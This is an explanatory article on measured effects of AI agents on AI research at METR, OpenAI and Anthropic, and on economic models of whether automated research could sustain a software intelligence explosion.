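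Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, explain this pattern by comparing research to picking apples. People can reach every apple on the tree, though slowly, while an agent quickly picks the low ones but can't reach the rest. The share of apples left on the tree is

remaining = λ × e^(−r_H × x_H − r_A × x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H × x_H)

where λ is the share of apples low enough for the agent, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are how quickly each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples and the second the high ones.

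The table shows what happens if λ is 0.4 and, for each $1,000 spent, r_A is 2 and r_H is 0.4.

| Spending | Apples an agent picks alone | Apples a person picks alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 35% | 33% |
| $2,000 | 39% | 55% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 86% |

With $1,000, the agent is slightly better value. Running it again adds almost nothing, because it has already found most of the improvements it can find. A new AI model that could find more would bring another quick gain, and then progress would return to the human pace. Under these assumptions, agents working alone produce a series of jumps, not a lasting increase in speed. The jumps could still look like smooth progress if companies released new models often enough.

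METR's curves roughly have this shape, with gains becoming more expensive as spending rises. But the newer agents were still finding small improvements after spending thousands of dollars, so they had not clearly reached a limit. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that human discoveries may create new easy gains for agents, a possibility the formula leaves out.

AI systems had already helped to set a few speedrun records before METR's study. One system replaced slow loops with faster library calls, for a gain of about 1.2%. *Aster* (2026) reports that another system shortened the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by refining kernels. These gains were ordinary for that stage of the contest. The average human record since January 2025 has gained only about 1.3%, far less than Muon's 21%. Agents have not matched Muon by finding a new method that also works in much larger models, which matters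 more than the size of any one gain.

### Unpublished research questions

In all of these searches, the agent had a number to improve. Much research has no such number, and researchers must decide which evidence would settle a question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on this kind of research using a method they call shadow evaluations. They took the main research questions of two conference papers that were still unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents wrote their own papers answering these questions, and researchers who had written the originals reviewed the results.

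An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two research questions. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when tables of data have changed too much for a model's predictions to be reliable. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and GPU time for experiments. Reviewers gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

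The agents did all the engineering, including literature reviews, repairs to broken GPU set-ups and hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the original researchers, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals for detecting changed data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed.

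More time or money would probably not have fixed this, since both agents spent less than half of the $3,000. Better criticism alone might not have helped either. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all of the same failures.

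AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* evaluates only two papers, a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Two of the researchers acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study. The team published the reviews, and the logs for one of the two questions, so that others can check its conclusions. The researchers leave open how much frontier progress depends on open-ended research. If most of that progress comes from improving measurable quantities, the agents' failures matter less.

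### Results with newer models

Newer models are better at choosing experiments, at least when the goal is clear. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight problems, such as selecting training data. Each model or expert chose the experiments, and the same AI agent wrote all the code, so programming skill made little difference. The best expert on each problem needed 2.3 times as much experiment compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

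This is a real improvement, but it is specific to problems that can be scored quickly and reliably. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though the sample was too small to be sure of the drop. Models were also worse than experts at recognising noise. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

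Extra compute does not reliably make up for poor choices. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each had up to 1,000 GPU-hours to train a model to follow instructions. People did not give higher ratings to the models from agents that used more GPU time. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to two others that had each taken about 1,000.

Jaffe and Sherburn also used a language model to look for new ideas in 540 of the AI systems' final solutions. It found no components that were missing from the existing literature. Most solutions either tuned a known recipe or combined several known methods. But the experts' solutions contained no new components either, and only 8% of them substantially modified an existing method. With a budget of 40 GPU-hours, combining known methods may have been the best strategy, so the test provides little evidence about whether an agent could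 invent something as useful as the transformer.

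## Measured effects of AI on the laboratories' own research

OpenAI and Anthropic use agents in their own research on a far larger scale than the outside tests did, and both have published figures on the results. Most of them measure work that might speed up progress rather than progress itself. Agents can write more code without completing more tasks, and researchers can run more experiments without finding better methods.

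The table's rows are ordered by the steps that lead from using AI to producing more capable models. OpenAI published its figures in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Anthropic published many of its own in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Each company measured its own research. METR calculated the figure in the last row from Anthropic's internal data.

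| Link in the chain | Main figure | Company measured |
|---|---|---|
| Use of agents | $2,400 a day for the median researcher in October 2026, at list prices | OpenAI |
| Code written | Over 80% of merged code in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Tasks completed | 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, in October 2026 | OpenAI |
| Experiments run | Highest number per experimenter on record in August 2026 | OpenAI |
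| Efficiency gained | No estimate of AI's effect in either company's posts | None |
| Capability improved | 1.9 times the earlier pace since October 2025 | Anthropic |

### More agents and more code

In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of agent time a day. By October, the median was four times as high. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 a day. Higher spending doesn't necessarily mean that researchers gain more from agents, since an agent also costs more when it struggles with a problem for hours.

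Anthropic attributes over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026 to Claude, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code without accounting for their quality.

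Suppose an engineer spends a share s of the day writing code, and AI makes that part k times as fast. If every result still needs the same mix of coding and other work, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If an engineer spends half their time writing code and that work becomes 8 times as fast, they get results 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time at all, the speed-up would be only 2×. This limit follows from Amdahl's law, which engineers first applied to computers. Anthropic has already met one such limit, because its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

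Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, used similar reasoning to interpret Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. A commenter on his analysis pointed out that the amount of code could at most double under these assumptions. The larger increase therefore suggests that engineers now produce more code for each result. Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years.

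### Which tasks agents complete

OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March 2026, and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

In its September post, OpenAI said it judged success by having an AI classifier examine tasks that researchers had given to agents. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need and left out those with uncertain outcomes, an exclusion that could bias the success rate in either direction. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The November rates include only tasks that agents completed without human intervention, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

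Success depends heavily on the kind of work:

| Work given to agents at OpenAI | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026). For example, if researchers delegated only monitoring and serving code, at the success rates in the table, agents would complete 36% of tasks when monitoring made up a fifth of them. They would complete 52% when it made up half, without improving at either task. Between January and August, OpenAI's researchers increased their use of agents especially for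 monitoring and technical help, which have high success rates.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real research. On METR's software tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it completed about half the tasks of that length. In October, OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of much shorter tasks. The two measures are not equivalent, because researchers choose what to delegate and may step in before an agent has finished. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of research project an agent can handle.

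Anthropic's largest reported gain comes from a task with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52× in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. The speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The test covers one kind of task and doesn't measure how much efficiency Anthropic has gained.

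Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" while people supervise. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the August figure. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The share measures how much control Anthropic has handed to Claude, so it could rise even if the work went no faster.

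### Choosing what to try

AI's ability to complete research tasks matters less if people remain much better at choosing them. Anthropic studied 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed several Claude models the work up to that point, asked them for the next step, and had another Claude judge the suggestions. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But in another 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

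OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited all of them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, some pre-training researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named, Infobae reports.

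### Experiments and efficiency

OpenAI's active experimenters each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since its records began in January 2025. The company's compute also grew considerably over that time, so agents may not account for all of the increase. More experiments also don't necessarily lead to better methods.

OpenAI has published the pre-training loss of its models, which is closer to a measure of results. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has improved greatly since GPT-5.3. The improvement could come from larger training runs or better data as well as better methods. OpenAI acknowledges that it measured loss on only a small amount of text, and a change of tokeniser may have distorted the comparison with older models.

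Researchers estimate much larger productivity gains from AI than anyone has measured directly. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. By October, staff who used its most capable internal model put the gain at about 12 times, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

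People can easily misjudge such gains. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reports the results of a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the trial is better evidence about people's judgement than about today's tools. In a May 2026 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) also found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed it.

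OpenAI instead asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its compute, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If output is proportional to team size and 60 people with agents get as much done as 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The two companies asked different questions, but 1.7× is so far below 12× that neither figure is safe to use alone.

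### Why a steady trend is ambiguous

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts many benchmarks on one scale, much as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra had the top score among the leading models, 166, and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen at a roughly steady 14 to 15 points a year. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the scores of its own models have risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

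The public trend shows no obvious break as companies began to use agents heavily. This could mean that agents have had little effect, or that they have made up for improvements becoming harder to find. Suppose yearly progress is 15 points multiplied by research effort and divided by difficulty, with both starting at 1:

| Situation | Research effort | Difficulty | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
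| AI has no effect and difficulty is unchanged | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| AI doubles research effort and difficulty doubles | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| Difficulty doubles and researchers have no AI | 1 | 2 | 7.5 |

The first two situations produce the same trend. Telling them apart requires knowing how fast progress would have been without AI. Growth in hiring and compute could also offset rising difficulty.

A faster trend would not prove that AI was responsible either. The speed-up in 2024 began when Claude was writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code. The first reasoning models, which appeared that September, are a more plausible explanation for at least part of the speed-up.

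### A doubling inside Anthropic

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses more direct evidence, which METR gathered over about 11 weeks by studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3× or 3×. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5× to 2.8×.

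METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos de inteligencia* reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Most of the benefit came from AI assisting researchers, not from agents working on their own.

A doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic can be consistent with Epoch AI's steady public trend, because Epoch AI follows the best models from any company, while METR included unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could instead support one jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7× to 1.9×.

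The index may overstate the improvement because it uses tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves on some points, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

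Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much". In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the speed-up at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. But METR, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may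 imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but did not take part in METR's review.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

To double the pace of capability progress, researchers would have to work more than twice as fast. Training compute also contributes to capability, so if it grows no faster than before, Cotra estimates that methods must improve roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments to find better methods. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and only labour speeds up, methods improve faster by a factor equal to the square root of the labour speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimate of 2.5 to 3 times, she estimates that researchers would initially have to work 4 to 9 times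 as fast.

The same reasoning shows what the staff estimates would imply. Ho and colleagues' main estimate attributed about 55% of the yearly rise in capability to better methods. With that share,

speed-up in capability = 0.45 + 0.55 × √(speed-up of researchers)

| Source of the estimate | Researchers | Better methods | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff, from the share of their team they would give up | 1.7× | 1.3× | 1.2× |
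| Anthropic staff, March 2026 | 4× | 2× | 1.6× |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 12× | 3.5× | 2.4× |

This calculation leaves out that improvements get harder to find. As researchers find the easier ones sooner, they need a larger speed-up to maintain the same pace. Cotra therefore guesses that a doubling now requires researchers to work about 10 times as fast. That is close to the 12× that Anthropic's staff report, but the agreement only weakly supports either number, because the staff figure comes from informal polls and hers depends on her assumption that labour and experiment compute matter equally.

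## Whether automated research could sustain an acceleration

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this doesn't show what will happen next. AI could bring a one-time speed-up, after which progress returns to its old pace. It could bring a faster but steady pace. Or the pace could keep rising, because each better model helps researchers find the next improvement sooner. In the invented example below, efficiency would double once a year without AI.

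| Doublings of efficiency | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16× |
| One-time speed-up | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 32× |
| Higher steady rate | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 256× |
| Continuing acceleration | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.75 | About 78,000× |

All three kinds of speed-up look the same in the first year. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists call the last kind a self-sustaining acceleration if it continues without growth in compute, staff or other outside inputs. Other writers call it a software intelligence explosion. Machines that can design better machines would cause one only if they get better at research faster than improvements get harder to find, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that with such machines there would "unquestionably be an intelligence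 explosion".

### A model with one feedback loop

The simplest model adapts one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general. If A is algorithmic efficiency and L is the amount of research labour,

growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

The constant k sets the overall speed. λ measures how much it helps to have more researchers working at the same time, and is usually below 1 because some researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, progress is half as fast once methods are four times as efficient.

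Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, L rises in proportion to A. With suitable units, L equals A and the formula becomes

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Doubling cumulative research effort then more than doubles efficiency, which provides more than enough AI labour for the next doubling.

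The table gives one case on each side of the threshold. In both, β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

| Time taken | λ = 0.3, r = 0.6 | λ = 0.7, r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 13.8 months | 10.4 months |
| Fifth doubling | 20.9 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 41.8 months | 3.4 months |
| All ten doublings | About 20 years | Just under 6 years |

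When r is 1.4, the doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 93 months. That is impossible, so the formula must stop being accurate before then.

Automation can speed up research even when r is below 1. If AI suddenly provided ten times as much labour and λ were 0.3, the growth rate would double. It would then fall as improvements became harder to find, so the result would be a one-time speed-up.

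### Returns to research effort in the past

Economists can estimate r from history without knowing λ and β separately. If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the continuous growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. The estimate therefore depends directly on the assumed rate of past progress. This table assumes that research effort tripled each year:

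| Yearly fall in the compute needed | r |
|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.4 |
| 2× | 0.6 |
| 3× | 1.0 |
| 6× | 1.6 |
| 10× | 2.1 |

Estimates of past rates of progress differ so much that r could be on either side of the threshold. One of Whitfill's calculations about differences between developers implies a rate of only 1.1× a year, which would put r below 0.1.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated the possible size of such an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation, lists their values of r in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, along with values from a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and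 colleagues and a 2025 article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
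| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the ranges include values above and below 1. The estimates also depend on which research input is used. Tadepalli uses staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4× a year. If he also counted experiment compute, his estimate of r would fall from 1.07 to about 0.8. If he instead used research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which have grown only about 23% a year, it would rise to 4 or more.

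Even if r is above 1, the acceleration could be brief. Davidson and Houlden guess that there is a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of progress at recent rates into less than one year, but only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

### More labour with the same compute

AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this need as one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model.

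Economists use an elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how easily one input can replace another. If L is research labour and E is experiment compute, both relative to their present amounts, the standard formula with equal weights is

research effort = (½ × L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × E^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to

research effort = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/E)

With ten times the labour and the same compute, research effort is 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 1.8 times its present level. Even unlimited labour would raise it only to 2 times. The result is very different if labour can replace compute more easily:

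| Elasticity σ | Effort with ten times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3× | No limit |

If σ is below 1 and compute stays fixed, research effort approaches a ceiling while improvements keep getting harder to find, so any acceleration must end, however large r is. If σ is exactly 1, effort has no ceiling, but it grows only with the square root of labour, so r must exceed 2 rather than 1 for progress to accelerate.

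The ceiling also depends on the weights given to labour and compute. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. If spending reflects how much each input currently contributes, labour should have a weight of one third, and the ceiling at a σ of 0.5 would be only 1.5×. But if labour has become much scarcer than compute and should have a weight of 0.8, the ceiling would be 5×.

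### Which compute to count

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on how AI companies responded to changes in the price of compute relative to wages. If companies use much more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes.

Their answer depends on how they define compute. When they counted all research compute, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean labour can easily replace compute. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments near the frontier, the estimate was −0.10 (standard error 0.18), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra compute.

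Suppose a company acquires ten times as many chips, but each experiment near the frontier also needs ten times as much compute. The company then has ten times the compute per researcher but can't run any more of these experiments than before.

Neither definition is clearly right. Many of the innovations Barnett studied took little compute, but small tests can miss methods whose gains grow with scale. The idea of an explosion on fixed hardware also assumes that companies stop enlarging their training runs, and it is unclear whether experiments would keep getting larger if they did. Whitfill and Wu warn that their measures of research compute and wages are limited, and Cunningham and colleagues call their findings inconclusive.

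A company could get better evidence by randomly giving some teams more compute and others more labour, which could come from AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheaper survey, in which managers would estimate how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Waiting for results

The time experiments take also limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose 60% of a research cycle is spent waiting for experiments and AI makes the other 40% ten times as fast. The new cycle takes 64% of the original time (60% + 4%), so researchers complete about 1.6 times as many cycles. Even if the other work took no time, the cycle would still take 60% of the original time.

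Researchers can avoid some of this delay by running many projects at once, if they have enough chips. But Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there is always a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Standard models allow for some duplicated work but assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell's counterexample is a factory that builds robots. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements.

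Experiments contain calculations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only technological advances such as faster chips can shorten each experiment. Researchers cannot try every possible model at once, because even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models.

Coordination is another reason. Automated researchers can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell thinks automation could bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together. But copies of one model tend to share biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

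Better tools, such as Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents, can raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. If this number rises as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual model still applies. If it rises somewhat more slowly, an explosion can still happen but takes longer. If it rises more slowly still, automation may produce a higher but steady rate of progress.

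The simple model gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose r is 1.4 and the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A, but the number who can usefully work together grows only as A^0.8. The effective r is then 1.4 × 0.8, or 1.12, and progress still accelerates. If the exponent is 0.6 instead, the effective r is 0.84, and progress slows. Nobody knows the real exponent. Trammell proposes measuring it by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model faster, and the same amount of time to work on it.

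### The time between generations of models

An improvement in AI helps future research only once it is in a model or tool that researchers use. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes this delay in a mathematical model similar to those used for epidemics. Its reproduction number compares how much a small gain in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder the gain makes further progress. If the number is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one generation of AI models to the next.

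If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a new generation takes six months, the extra gain can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 every six months, however quickly research proceeds in between. A reproduction number above 1 might therefore have little visible effect at first. Conversely, hiring people and buying chips can produce rapid progress even when the number is below 1.

A group of companies can exceed the threshold even if each one is below it. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 at the other. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Burtsev also shows that an acceleration can end as the ideas within one approach run out, although a new architecture could provide more. His numerical examples are illustrations, not forecasts.

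### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback into links that researchers could measure separately. Better methods make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and research effort produces better methods. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The strength of the whole loop is the product of the elasticities along it:

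strength = returns to research effort × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. One weak link can therefore stop it.

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Data on training compute suggest that making methods 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. They assumed that efficiency and research effort had both tripled each year, which puts the returns to research effort at 1. To sustain an acceleration, each additional point must then raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

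They estimated that the real increase has been about 9% per point. This assumes that researchers became four times as productive, as a survey of Anthropic staff suggests, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56, which is not enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

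This result is very uncertain. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and staff reported it for Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. But an average over the whole period could understate the current effect, because newer models seem to help more per point. If the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff reported in October came from the same 16-point rise, the strength would be about 1, but they were describing a newer model, which presumably has a higher score.

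The assumed rate of past progress matters even more. If efficiency had risen 10× a year, the returns to research effort would be 2.1. Each point would then need to add only about 7% to research effort, so the estimated 9% would be enough. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### Growth spurts and money

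A feedback loop that is strong enough now to sustain an acceleration may weaken later. Suppose training splits its compute equally between two processes, and AI cuts the compute one of them needs by a factor of 100. Total efficiency rises only 1.98-fold, because the other process still needs as much compute as before. Further improvements to the first process would then have almost no effect. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

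An acceleration could also be limited to a narrow set of abilities. AI might improve quickly at optimising code and solving mathematics problems, but slowly at tasks whose results are hard to judge. The improvements in code and mathematics would be enough to speed up some AI research.

Revenue creates another feedback loop, because more capable models can earn more money to pay for more chips and data, which could remove some of the bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economy-wide version of this loop to be slower than the feedback from research alone. The resulting acceleration would also not be software-only, because compute would be growing.

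### More tasks or more work on each task

In the simple model, research labour is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much work a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks without doing more work in total. An acceleration requires returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

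His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The capability figure comes from METR's time horizons and the lengths of its test tasks, which imply that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This figure is the weaker part of the calculation, because only 15 tasks with measured lengths take people more than four hours, and none takes more than 18.5. OpenAI's agents also fail at many real research tasks that are much shorter than their benchmark horizons.

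To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. The result depends mainly on how quickly efficiency has improved. None of the fifth of combinations with the slowest improvement produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of improvement would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

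The calculation also leaves out the compute needed to run experiments. It shows that AI labour might improve fast enough to sustain an acceleration, but not that there would be enough chips to test the resulting ideas.

### Gains that depended on growing compute

Historical estimates of r come from years in which training compute grew rapidly. If better methods saved more because training runs were growing, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. Forethought calculated halving times from the MIT experiments. If research effort tripled each year, a halving time of 7 months gives an r of 1.08, while the 13-month halving time at a fixed 10^18 FLOP gives 0.58.

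In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two formulas. C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute:

usual assumption: C = A × T

extreme scale dependence: C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 100. Under the second formula, raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 leaves C at 10,000 unless T also grows. Automated researchers could therefore discover excellent methods that nobody has enough compute to use.

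But the past may not show how research would go with fixed compute. Companies had good reason to look for methods that worked in larger training runs, because they expected to build larger models. If compute stopped growing, they could look for methods that make better use of small runs, as many university researchers already do. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think rapid progress might still be possible if researchers changed what they looked for.

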